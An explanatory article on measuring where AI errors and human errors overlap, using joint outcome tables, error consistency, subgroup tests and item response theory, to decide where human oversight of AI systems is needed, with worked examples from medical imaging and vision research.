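# Comparing AI errors with human errors to decide where human oversight is needed

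## What is being compared, and why is the overall error rate not enough?

Comparing AI errors with human errors means giving an AI system and people the same cases, checking both sets of answers against the correct ones, and recording which cases each gets wrong. Organisations use these comparisons to decide where a person should check the system's work or take it over. For example, a hospital with software that reads medical images must decide whether a doctor looks at all of the images, some of them or none.

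The usual evidence for deciding where human oversight is needed is a pair of error rates, one for people and one for the AI. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) reports that doctors were wrong on roughly 5.5% of retinal photographs when diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and an algorithm was wrong on 4%. The error rate fell further, to roughly 3.5%, when the algorithm took only some of the photographs and doctors read the rest, so giving the algorithm every photograph, as the two averages would suggest, was not the best choice. Dividing the work helped partly because the algorithm's errors were very unevenly spread. It made none on roughly 40% of the photographs and far more than its average on a small set. Doctors also had fewer photographs to read, so several could look at each one. Because this accounts for part of the improvement, the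 drop to 3.5% overstates the gain from doctors and the algorithm making errors on different photographs.

### Errors, correct answers and error profiles

Identifying an error requires a reference answer. Raghu and colleagues write the true value of a case x as a(x), and define the algorithm's error on that case, g(x), as a loss that grows with the distance between its output and a(x). They define the human error, f(x), in the same way. An error rate is the average of g or f over all cases. Averaging removes the information about which cases had errors, so the algorithm and the human can have the same error rate but make their errors on entirely different cases.

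Reference answers are seldom perfect. For some tasks, a later event confirms the correct answer, but for others, such as reading retinal photographs, the reference is a consensus of doctors, who can all be wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate, but label errors within that limit could still distort a comparison. If 5% of labels were wrong, that share would be larger than the 1.5-point gap between doctors and the algorithm in the retinopathy example.

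Errors also differ in kind. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) distinguished errors of kind, errors of amount, delays, and steps out of order. Errors differ in harm too. On a brain scan, a missed bleed and a false alarm each count as one error, though the missed bleed is usually far worse. A decision-maker's *error profile* is how its errors are distributed across types of cases, kinds of mistake and degrees of harm.

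A simple way to account for harm is to multiply every algorithmic error by a factor λ, as Raghu and colleagues do for a planner who minds machine errors more than human ones. Even with a large λ, the doctors don't get all the work back, because the algorithm was able to pick out a large set of photographs on which it made no errors, and the weighted error on those stays at zero however large λ is.

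### The joint outcome table

Take 1,000 cases that an AI system and a person have each judged separately. Every case falls into one of four groups, and the four counts together make up the *joint outcome table*:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 820 | 80 |
| **AI wrong** | 60 | 40 |

The counts are invented, but the same arithmetic works for any such table. The AI is right on 820 + 80 = 900 cases, an accuracy of 90%. The person is right on 820 + 60 = 880, or 88%. The AI therefore has a slightly lower error rate, 10% compared with 12%.

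On 60 of the 1,000 cases, though, the person is right and the AI is wrong. This 6% is the *opportunity*, the most that the person's answers could repair. On 80 cases the AI is right and the person is wrong. This 8% is the *override risk*, because using the person's answer in those cases would replace a right answer with a wrong one. (Shi and colleagues write Ω for the opportunity and R for the risk.) The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's 100 errors on which the person is right, which is 60%. The opportunity and the catch rate are easy to confuse because both describe the same 60 cases. If the AI erred on only 10 of 1,000 cases, a 60% catch rate would mean at most six repairs.

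Now imagine a perfect chooser, someone who always picks the right answer when either the AI or the person has it. The chooser fails only on the 40 cases that both get wrong, and so reaches 96%. That is 6 points above the AI and 8 above the person. In general:

chooser's accuracy = AI accuracy + opportunity = human accuracy + override risk

The gain over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of opportunity and override risk, here 6 points.

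The opportunity is a ceiling, and real choosers do much worse. Always siding with the person gives the person's accuracy of 88%. Tossing a coin on the 140 cases where exactly one of the two is right would, on average, give 70 correct answers there and 89% overall, which is worse than leaving the AI alone. To beat the AI, a chooser has to pick correctly on more than 80 of those 140 cases (57%), which takes some skill at telling whose answer to trust.

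None of this can be worked out from the two accuracies. The AI makes 100 errors and the person makes 120, and those errors may coincide as far as the numbers allow, or not at all:

| | Greatest overlap | The example | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 880 | 820 | 780 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 80 | 120 |
| Only the person right | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0% | 6% | 10% |
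| Override risk | 2% | 8% | 12% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Perfect chooser | 90% | 96% | 100% |

In every column the AI scores 90% and the person 88%. With the greatest overlap, the person misses everything the AI misses and 20 cases more, so the person's answers could never correct the AI's errors and could sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. With no overlap, at least one of them is right on every case. An organisation that knows only the accuracies can't tell which of these situations it is in. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 12 cases, but in the example both are wrong on 40. Overlap beyond what the accuracies alone would produce is called *error consistency*.

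### Human oversight and the jobs it involves

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when needed, for example by correcting its work or taking over, and they succeed if harms become less likely and less severe. A colleague who happens to notice a mistake is not providing oversight in this sense, because somebody has to assign the job and train people for it. Overseers also need the power to act, since a radiologist who spots a wrong finding but cannot change the report does not prevent any harm.

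Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effective oversight, each more demanding than the one before. At the level of *handover*, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The joint table is of limited use here because the AI may have produced no answer to compare. Handover depends instead on whether the person knows the situation well enough to step in. *Error detection* means identifying inadequate outputs and deciding whether to override them, and the catch rate comes closest to measuring it. *Synergy* means the person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the good ones alone, well enough that the two together do better than either could alone, which in the example means beating 90%.

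A reviewer can detect many of the AI's errors without achieving synergy. For example, a reviewer who corrects 50 of the AI's errors but changes 55 of its correct answers to wrong ones lowers accuracy to 89.5%. The hospital might still want that reviewer if the corrected errors were missed bleeds and the new errors only led to a few unnecessary second looks. The joint table does not show this difference in harm, which the definition is about, because it counts every error equally.

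The evidence an organisation needs also depends on the job it gives the person. If the person decides instead of the AI, the joint table applies fairly directly, provided the people in it worked without seeing the AI's answers, as they would in the job. But the organisation needs to know how accurate people are on the cases that reach them. If those are the hard ones, 88% may be a poor guide.

Unlike someone working alone, a reviewer can already see the AI's answer. People tend to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, which is called *automation bias*, so a catch rate measured on people working alone does not apply to reviewers. Shi and colleagues therefore define opportunity and risk separately for each form of assistance the human gets. If the person who caught 60 errors unaided catches only 30 as a reviewer, and wrongly overturns 3% of the AI's 900 correct answers (27), a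 thousand reviews produce a net gain of three correct answers. Finding this out requires testing reviewers with the AI's answers in view and counting both the errors they fix and the correct answers they overturn.

Monitoring a sample of the AI's work has little effect on individual cases, but is meant to reveal when the system as a whole is going wrong. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from correcting single outputs in real time. In their example, software looks for bleeding on head scans. A radiologist overrides a wrong finding for one patient, while a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the software's performance over time. If the pattern is bad enough, a committee can restrict the software to certain patient groups.

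For a person monitoring an AI, the sample size matters as much as the catch rate. A random 50 of the 1,000 cases would contain about five AI errors, and a person with a 60% catch rate would recognise about three of them. Over several such samples, that may be enough to notice if the error rate doubles. But samples of this size are far too small to detect rare failures reliably, because a fault that affects 5 cases in 1,000 would be absent from about 77% of them. People are also bad at long stretches of passive watching because their attention flags, as Gaube and colleagues point out.

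### Dividing work by who does it better

Engineers were comparing people with machines to divide work between them long before anyone drew up joint tables for AI systems. The best-known attempt is a 1951 study by Fitts and colleagues, ten psychologists writing for the US Air Navigation Development Board. They judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at working quickly, applying force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively, computing, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should give each function to whichever side does it better.

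That rule has the same weakness as a comparison of error rates. It assigns the whole function to whichever performs better, the person or the machine, even where the other would have been right on many of the cases the better performer gets wrong. The list is also "now well out of date", according to Sheridan in *Automation as alien*, because sensors and computers have overtaken people on many of the abilities it described as human strengths. Fitts and colleagues had partly expected this, and wrote that nobody could foresee what machines people might build.

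They were also warier of human monitors than many later designers. They considered four arrangements, from fully automatic control to human control with better instruments, and singled out automatic control with a human monitor as one that might often work poorly, because people with little to do become bored and inattentive. They suggested having machines monitor people instead. This was a hypothesis, and they asked for studies in power plants and military lookout posts to test it.

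A deeper objection is that people change once a machine takes over part of their work. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), argue that automation transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so asking "who does what" cannot settle how people and machines should work together. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this earlier in process plants, where operators' physical skills and ready access to knowledge fade without use. Operators who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process is doing, but an operator who has only been watching lacks that understanding when the alarm sounds.

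Bainbridge saw a further irony in asking operators to check a system that management installed because it does the job better than they do. The joint table shows that such checking can still help, since a person with 88% accuracy can correct some of the mistakes of an AI with 90% accuracy. But the problem remains where the computer weighs too many factors too quickly for anyone to follow in real time.

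Fitts and colleagues also knew that skills fade, and gave the example of a pilot who relies on the autopilot and loses skill at manual control. So the objection applies more to treating their list as a rule than to the study itself. *The generative paradox* (2026) includes this in its method by treating the capability that people keep or lose as one outcome of how an organisation divides the work. The human figures in a joint table can change in the same way. If they date from before the AI arrived, they describe people who did the whole job every day. After some years of seeing only what the software passes on, the same people may catch fewer than 60 of its 100 errors, or perhaps more, if handling mostly hard cases turns out to be good practice. An organisation will not know which until it measures again.

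## How is the overlap between AI errors and human errors measured?

An AI system and a person who are both usually right will agree on most cases, even if their errors are unrelated. A measure of overlap has to separate the agreement that accuracy alone explains from any agreement beyond that.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency as a way to compare image-recognition systems with people. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for how far two raters agree. Error consistency, written κ, ignores which answer each party gave and uses only whether the answer was right:

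κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share that two parties with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were independent, which is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. For the example of 1,000 cases, with both right on 820 and both wrong on 40:

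- observed agreement = 0.82 + 0.04 = 0.86
- expected agreement = 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.804
- κ = (0.86 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.056 / 0.196 ≈ 0.29

A κ of 1 means that the two parties err on exactly the same cases. A κ of 0 means that their errors overlap as much as independent errors would, and a negative κ means that they overlap less.

Anyone who has κ and both accuracies can work back to the joint outcome table. The cases on which exactly one party is right make up the opportunity plus the override risk, and the difference between those two equals the difference in accuracy. So:

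opportunity = ½ × [(1 − κ) × (1 − expected agreement) − (AI accuracy − human accuracy)]

In the example this is ½ × (0.14 − 0.02), or 6%, as before. Without the accuracies, κ says little about the opportunity, as these invented cases show:

| AI accuracy | Human accuracy | How the errors fall | κ | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | Greatest overlap | 0.90 | 0% |
| 90% | 88% | The example | 0.29 | 6% |
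| 90% | 88% | No overlap | −0.12 | 10% |
| 95% | 75% | Greatest overlap | 0.27 | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | No overlap | −0.11 | 10% |
| 90% | 100% | The person makes no errors | 0 | 10% |

The second and fourth rows have almost the same κ, but in one the person could correct more than half of the AI's errors, while in the other they could correct none because they miss everything the AI misses.

### Where the measure breaks down

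The fourth row shows how a gap in accuracy limits κ, a fault that *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) examines in detail. If a person is wrong on 25% of cases and an AI on only 5%, κ cannot rise above 0.27, however much their errors overlap. It can reach 1 only if the two accuracies are equal.

κ also has a lower limit, which depends on accuracy. When both parties are 90% accurate and never err on the same case, they match on 80% of cases, while chance would give 82%. κ is then (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11, the lowest possible value at that accuracy. κ can reach −1 only when both parties are right half the time. So at high accuracy, even a κ slightly below zero can mean that the two share no errors.

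If one party is always right and the other makes errors, κ is zero no matter how many errors the other makes. In the last row of the table, the person could correct every AI error, yet κ is the same as for two parties whose errors are independent. If both parties are always right, κ is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

Rare errors also make κ unstable. Suppose the example had only 100 cases in the same proportions, including four that both parties get wrong. If the reference answer to one of those four were wrong and both parties had been right, correcting it would lower κ from 0.29 to 0.22, a drop of almost a quarter.

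### Overlap as copying

Klein and colleagues also give κ a more concrete meaning. Suppose the person copies the AI's result, right or wrong, on a random share of cases and works independently on the rest. The two then match on every copied case and at the chance rate on the others. If their accuracies are equal, κ equals the share of cases copied.

When the accuracies differ, κ is the copied share multiplied by a correction factor:

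factor = 2p(1 − p) / (1 − expected agreement)

where p is the accuracy of the party being copied. In the example, a person copying the AI would have to copy about 31% of its results to produce a κ of 0.29, whereas an AI copying the person would have to copy about 27%. The two figures differ because the factor depends on who copies whom.

The copying model describes only how strong the overlap is, not what causes it. In the example, the person never sees the AI's answers, so no copying takes place. The person and the AI may look for the same features, or some cases may be too blurred or ambiguous for anyone to get right.

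The factor equals 1 when the party being copied is right exactly half the time, so Klein and colleagues recommend tests on which people are right and wrong equally often. More generally, they advise aiming for an accuracy of around 75% and staying below 90%. An organisation deciding about oversight can rarely follow either rule with its own cases, because it is unlikely to consider using a system that gets a quarter of them wrong. It could add harder cases, but the result would then describe those cases rather than the ones it usually handles.

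### How many cases a comparison needs

Early studies often reported κ as a single number. Klein and colleagues show how to put an interval around it by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data already collected. They would draw 1,000 cases at random from a test of 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping the two parties' results on each case together. They would then recalculate κ, repeat both steps many times, and use the range that holds the middle 95% of the values as the interval.

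For the 1,000-case example, the interval runs from roughly 0.20 to 0.37. With 100 cases in the same proportions, it would run from about 0 to 0.55, which is compatible with anything from independent errors to heavy overlap. In the simulations by Klein and colleagues, intervals were still about 0.2 wide at 400 cases, and wider when accuracy was close to 100%. Small tests of very accurate parties also tend to underestimate κ, because some resamples contain no errors by one party and so give a κ of zero. Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 cases for each party as a rule of thumb.

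This takes a lot of people's time. A radiologist who spends three minutes on each scan would need 50 hours to read 1,000 scans, and a second radiologist working at the same pace would need another 50.

### Comparing the wrong answers themselves

Two decision-makers can get the same case wrong but give different answers. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one system that mistakes bears for cats and another that mistakes bears for books. Error consistency treats these as the same error, so the paper adds two measures that take into account what the wrong answers were.

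*Misclassification agreement* measures how often an AI and a person give the same wrong answer, beyond chance, on the cases they both get wrong. For each answer, the share of these cases on which the AI gave it is multiplied by the share on which the person gave it, and the chance level is the sum of these products. If the AI and the person gave the same wrong answer on 24 of their 40 shared errors (60%), and the chance level is 36%, misclassification agreement is (0.60 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.38.

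Whether the AI and the person make the same error matters to a checker who compares their separate answers. The same wrong answer from both looks like confirmation, while two different wrong answers at least show that something needs another look.

*Class-level error divergence* compares which wrong answers two parties tend to give, and it works even if they judged different cases. For each true category, such as "bear", it calculates what share of each party's errors went to each wrong answer. It then compares the two distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance that is 0 when they are identical. The final score is an average over the categories, weighted towards those with more errors. An organisation could use it to compare a new system with old records of human mistakes, even if the original cases were gone.

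The drawback is that the score contains no information about which cases went wrong. If an AI and a person both mistake dogs for wolves, but never the same dogs, their divergence is close to zero even though each could correct all of the other's errors. Neither measure adds much on a yes-or-no question, because there is only one possible wrong answer.

Xu and colleagues compared the measures on image tests that both people and models had taken, and found many pairs with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, or the reverse. The first pattern appeared mostly on badly distorted images, where both members of the pair had low accuracy. The second appeared mostly at high accuracy, which leaves few shared errors to measure. They caution that all of these measures may be unreliable when accuracy is nearly perfect.

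### What image recognition shows

Most of the evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers can show people and models the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition, with people who saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Each image in one set combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was 0.080 between people and AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012. More accurate networks did not make more human-like errors on these images, though they did on silhouettes.

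Part of the difference comes from the accuracy limit. Two people usually have similar accuracies, while a network and a person may not, so κ can be higher between two people. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% accuracy and the networks 54%, so κ could not have exceeded about 0.56 even if the networks had missed every image that people missed. But 0.068 is so far below 0.56 that the limit is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

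Geirhos and a larger team extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 kinds of image change in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts the agreement between people in that study at about 0.39. That level of agreement has become a common benchmark, which researchers call the human-human ceiling because they don't expect a model to match people better than people match one another. When Klein and colleagues bootstrapped the 2021 data, the gap between people and models remained, but the finer ranking of models was not reliable because every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'.

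Since then, many models have become more accurate than people on such tests, but the images they get wrong have not changed to the same extent. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six distortions unlikely to appear in training data, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures, and tested 19 people in a laboratory. The average person was right on 47% of the images and the best on 55%, while the most accurate model in their results reached 67.5%. Error consistency between models and people was between 0.15 and 0.45 (the main text gives 0 to 0.4), about the same as for older models. If a model is right on 67.5% of images and a person on 47%, that range means that the model would be wrong and the person right on roughly 4% to 11% of all images. People could therefore correct some errors even of a model far more accurate than the average person. Each person saw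 different images, so the study has no figure for error consistency between people for comparison.

Tests that mix easy and hard images raise another problem. If humans and the AI both recognise the clear half of a test and both fail on the blurred half, κ will be close to 1 even if they rely on different features. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, dealt with this by grouping images by how hard people found them. For each kind and strength of distortion, they converted human accuracy to log-odds, subtracted the average for undistorted images, and divided by the spread of the undistorted results. This put blur, noise and low contrast on one scale. They sorted the conditions into four bands and left out the hardest, where people were only guessing.

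Error consistency was higher between people than between people and almost all of the 31 models, and the study concludes that no model came near the human ceiling overall. On misclassification agreement, however, several models came close to the human level under mild distortion, which suggests that some images mislead people and models towards the same wrong answer. The ranking of models also changed with difficulty. Convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers (a newer design) were when distortion was mild, but further from people when it was severe, a reversal that a single κ for the whole test would not have shown.

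Those 31 models do not include the large commercial systems of 2026, some of which have reached the human-human ceiling on at least one task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had also classified. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, 30 stayed below the ceiling, typically at about 78% of it. The other four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched or passed it. With only 80 images, the intervals are wide, and Athreya and Malladi describe their result as parity.

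A model could also exceed the ceiling, agreeing with individual people better than they agree with each other. People blink, misread the options or click on the wrong one, and one person's slips rarely coincide with another's. A model could exceed the ceiling if it made no such slips but found difficult what people in general find difficult. Models are somewhat inconsistent too. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), a study of how models follow paths in images, repeated runs of the same model had a κ of 0.64 to 0.96 with each other. When two runs failed on the same image, they gave an identical wrong answer between 42% and 74% of the time. Chance can explain very little of that, because the answer was a sequence of eight colours.

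Which errors count as human also depends on the conditions under which people are tested. A hospital whose doctors read scans carefully, for example, would learn little from comparing a model with doctors who only glanced at them. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked people 960 questions about images under four viewing conditions. People were right 67% of the time when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81% of the time when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. The chance-corrected agreement between one person and the majority of the others rose from 0.37 to 0.63. Models that process the image and the question separately had errors most like those of people who had only glimpsed the image, though accuracy explained most of the resemblance. Models that process the two together tended to err more like people who had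 taken their time, and accuracy did not explain that overlap.

Results from vision may not carry over to text. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, a 2026 study of everyday reasoning, compared people with several language models on questions such as what happens to soup over time. In 15 of the 22 combinations of question type and prompt format, the responses of one small model, gemma-4-12b, correlated with individual people's responses as strongly as people's responses correlated with each other. Correlation between responses is a different measure from κ, so the figures cannot be compared directly, but the large gap between machines and people in the early vision studies clearly does not hold in general.

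### Severity, and whether low overlap helps

Neither the joint table nor any of the three measures accounts for harm. A low κ would show that an AI and a radiologist err on different brain scans, but not whether the AI's errors are missed bleeds. Even with many possible answers, class-level error divergence gives no extra weight to a confusion that could kill someone. To include severity, an organisation has to record it for each case and draw up a separate joint table for the serious errors. Serious errors are usually the rarest, so their estimates will have the widest intervals, even though precision matters most for them.

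An organisation also can't tell from κ alone whether it should want the overlap to be high or low. Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model with human-like errors is easier to predict and that people will find its failures more acceptable. They did not test this on people overseeing a model, but it is plausible. A reviewer without time to check everything will tend to check the cases that seem hard, and so miss the AI's errors if they occur in other cases.

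When a second reader judges every case without seeing the AI's answer, lower overlap increases both the opportunity and the override risk. If κ in the example fell from 0.29 to 0 while both accuracies stayed the same, the opportunity would rise from 6% to 8.8% and the override risk from 8% to 10.8%. Whoever chose between the two answers would then have more errors they could correct, but also more right answers they could discard.

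## How are errors measured across different types of cases?

In the 1,000-case example, the 60 cases on which only the person is right could be scattered through the whole workload or concentrated in one part of it. To find out, an organisation has to divide the cases into *case types*, groups defined by features that are visible before anyone knows the correct answer. Suppose the cases are head scans. Type B covers patients who have had brain surgery, and type A covers everyone else:

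| | Type A | Type B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Both right | 705 | 115 | 820 |
| Only the AI right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Only the person right | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| AI error rate | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Person's error rate | 11.3% | 15% | 12% |
| Catch rate | 25% | 69% | 60% |

The AI is better overall and much better on type A, but on type B it gets 80 scans wrong while the person gets only 30 wrong. Type B contains 55 of the 60 AI errors that the person could correct. A person who rechecked type A could correct five AI errors but could also change 75 correct answers to wrong ones.

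The overall result also depends on the mix of cases. With these error rates, the AI makes fewer errors overall only if type B is less than about 26% of the workload. At a hospital that specialises in brain surgery, the share might be 40%, and the AI would then be wrong on 17.5% of scans and the person on about 13%. So an overall comparison from one hospital can be wrong for another, even if the AI and the people each have the same error rates on each type of case at both hospitals.

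### Telling a real difference from chance

When two parties judge the same cases, the usual way to test for a difference in accuracy is McNemar's test. It leaves out the cases on which both are right or both are wrong, because those add equally to the two error rates. If the parties were equally accurate, each remaining case would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

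χ² = (only AI right − only person right)² / (only AI right + only person right)

For all 1,000 cases, the statistic is (80 − 60)² / 140, or about 2.9, and the p-value is about 0.09. If the AI and humans were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time, so the test doesn't firmly establish that the AI is better overall. For type B, the counts are 5 and 55, the statistic is about 42, and p is far below 0.001. Type A gives an equally clear result in the opposite direction, in the AI's favour, so the two large differences nearly cancel out in the total.

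In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report real counts of this kind, though they compare AI systems with each other, not with humans. They gave 198 science questions to a language model alone and to the same model inside each of three agent programs that let it use tools. Each program solved 8 to 13 questions that the model alone had missed, but failed on 18 to 36 that it had solved. Within those ranges, a gain of 13 and a loss of 18 could easily be due to chance (p about 0.37), but a gain of 8 and a loss of 36 could not.

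If the AI makes no errors on n cases of some type, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At that rate, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is about 5%, since (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 0.05. An AI that makes no errors on 50 cases could therefore still have an error rate of up to 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without an error. If the type makes up 1% of the workload, a random sample would need 300,000 cases to include that many, so testers need to collect rare types deliberately and then weight the results by each type's actual share of the workload.

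The rule also limits what can be concluded from the retinopathy result of Raghu and colleagues, whose algorithm made no errors on a large set of photographs. If such a set had 1,000 photographs, the true error rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, a planner who counts each machine error as 20 human errors would get a weighted error rate of 6%.

### Groups chosen in advance

The simplest way to find a type B is to list plausible groups before looking at any results. Radiologists might suggest grouping scans by whether the patient has had surgery or by the make of the scanner. But each group tested adds another chance of a false find. If none of 20 groups differs from the rest, independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of flagging at least one.

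*meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction to account for testing many groups. With 20 groups, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The toolbox also compares each group only once, with cases that differ from it on every defining feature. Young women, for example, are compared with patients who are neither young nor women. This takes 20 tests for 20 groups, whereas comparing every pair would take 190. *meval* also warns against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. The difference in type B is large enough to remain significant after almost any correction, but a split of 5 against 15 (p about 0.025) would not be significant after correcting for 20 groups.

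Researchers who choose groups in advance can only use information that somebody recorded. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a model that detects enlarged hearts, using 22,281 chest X-rays with unusually rich patient records. The model's accuracy was almost the same for men (88%) and women (87%), and ranged from 80% to 94% across all the recorded groups. Few developers report even basic groups. In a review the paper cites, fewer than 19% of AI devices approved in the US had results by age, and fewer than 4% had information on race or ethnicity.

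Accuracy also didn't show what kind of errors the model made. The model was right on 87% of images even though it found only 47% of the enlarged hearts, because most images showed normal hearts. It found 59% of the enlarged hearts when the X-ray beam entered from the back, which shows the heart closer to its true size, and 46% when the beam entered from the front.

### Searching for groups with high error

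*Slice discovery* automatically searches for groups of similar cases on which a model often fails, without a predefined list of groups. Bissoto and colleagues sorted the X-rays into 15 clusters using the heart model's scores and a general vision-language model's numerical descriptions of the images. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, a wider spread than across the recorded groups.

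Part of that spread comes from the method. The worst cluster consisted almost entirely of images that the model had marked as showing an enlarged heart, so nearly every normal heart in it was an error. Its 61% accuracy is roughly the share of those positive answers that were correct. A hospital could still use that information, since it sees the model's score immediately, but the cluster did not represent a hidden kind of patient. Other clusters were harder to explain. Two had similar patient records, yet the model found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other.

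For text, *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill each test question requires, then groups similar skills into a tree of broad and narrow topics. A statistical test at each branch checks whether accuracy is below a chosen threshold. The method reports a broad topic such as algebra only if its larger subtopics are weak too. On a mathematics test, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 75% of questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49% of those about geometry with trigonometry. Zeng and colleagues did not correct for the number of branches tested, so some of the weak topics could be due to chance, but they did check the results on separate questions.

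People can also misread what a search finds. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs on which an object detector often failed, and asked them to describe where the detector was weak. The researchers then tested the detector on other photographs that matched each description. Only 51% of the 136 descriptions they could check picked out a group on which accuracy was at least 20 points lower than usual. Descriptions were correct 73% of the time with one search algorithm, 49% with another, and 35% when students saw a random selection of the detector's errors.

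A description that fitted most of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer. The algorithms search for errors, so they may select the snowy street scenes that a detector got wrong and leave out those it got right. The group would then seem to show clearly that the detector has trouble with snow, even if it handles snow well.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a way to check whether a model's higher error rate on some types of cases is due to chance. They fix a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a question is long, and measure how much the error rate differs between cases with and without each feature. They then shuffle the feature labels among the cases to see how large a difference arises by chance. If a feature's difference stands out from those, the check confirms it only if cases set aside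 from the start also show a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction. The check confirmed a weakness in a test they had built to contain one, where a model was wrong on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. On samples from two public benchmarks, an existing search tool found groups with high error rates, but the check confirmed none of the features on the list.

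The benchmarks may still have had weak groups. The samples had 150 and 115 questions, and in simulations of those sizes the check confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. To be confirmed 80% of the time, a difference had to be about 36 points in the larger sample and 46 in the smaller. The AI's error rates on types A and B differ by 37.5 points, so a search on 150 cases could miss even that gap. The new check was also no better than older methods at avoiding false positives. In simulations of the smaller benchmark with no real pattern, it wrongly confirmed a pattern 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a standard correction.

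Small groups are especially unreliable. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) warns that these groups may not reappear when researchers split the data differently, and recommends repeating the analysis without the smallest ones. Even a group that reappears may not reflect a separate fault. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that fixing a model's errors in one group also improved its performance on overlapping groups.

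All these searches use only the AI's errors, so the groups they find may be just as hard for people. An organisation that has both AI and human results on the same cases could instead search for groups in which the person is often right and the AI wrong.

### Questions that are harder for AI than for people

Researchers who design exams have long had to separate a hard question from a weak candidate. *Item response theory* does this by giving each question (an "item") a difficulty b and each test-taker an ability θ:

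probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number *a* describes how sharply the question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. A candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. But difficulties calculated from people's answers may not hold for AI. *Position* (2025), a critique of giving human tests to AI systems, points out that a language model is not part of the population used to calibrate the test.

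*Differential item functioning* tests for this one question at a time, by asking whether AI systems and people with the same overall score have different chances of getting it right. The Mantel–Haenszel method sorts test-takers into bands by score and compares the odds of success within each band. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

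Here A and B are the numbers of people in a band who got the question right and wrong, C and D are the same counts for AI runs, and N is the sum of all four. Suppose 80 people are right and 20 wrong in one band, while five AI runs are right and five wrong. In the next band, the counts are 90 and 10 for people and six and four for AI. Then α = (400/110 + 360/110) / (100/110 + 60/110) = 4.75, so people's odds of answering correctly are almost five times those of AI systems with similar overall scores. Testing bodies count a ratio of 2 or more as large.

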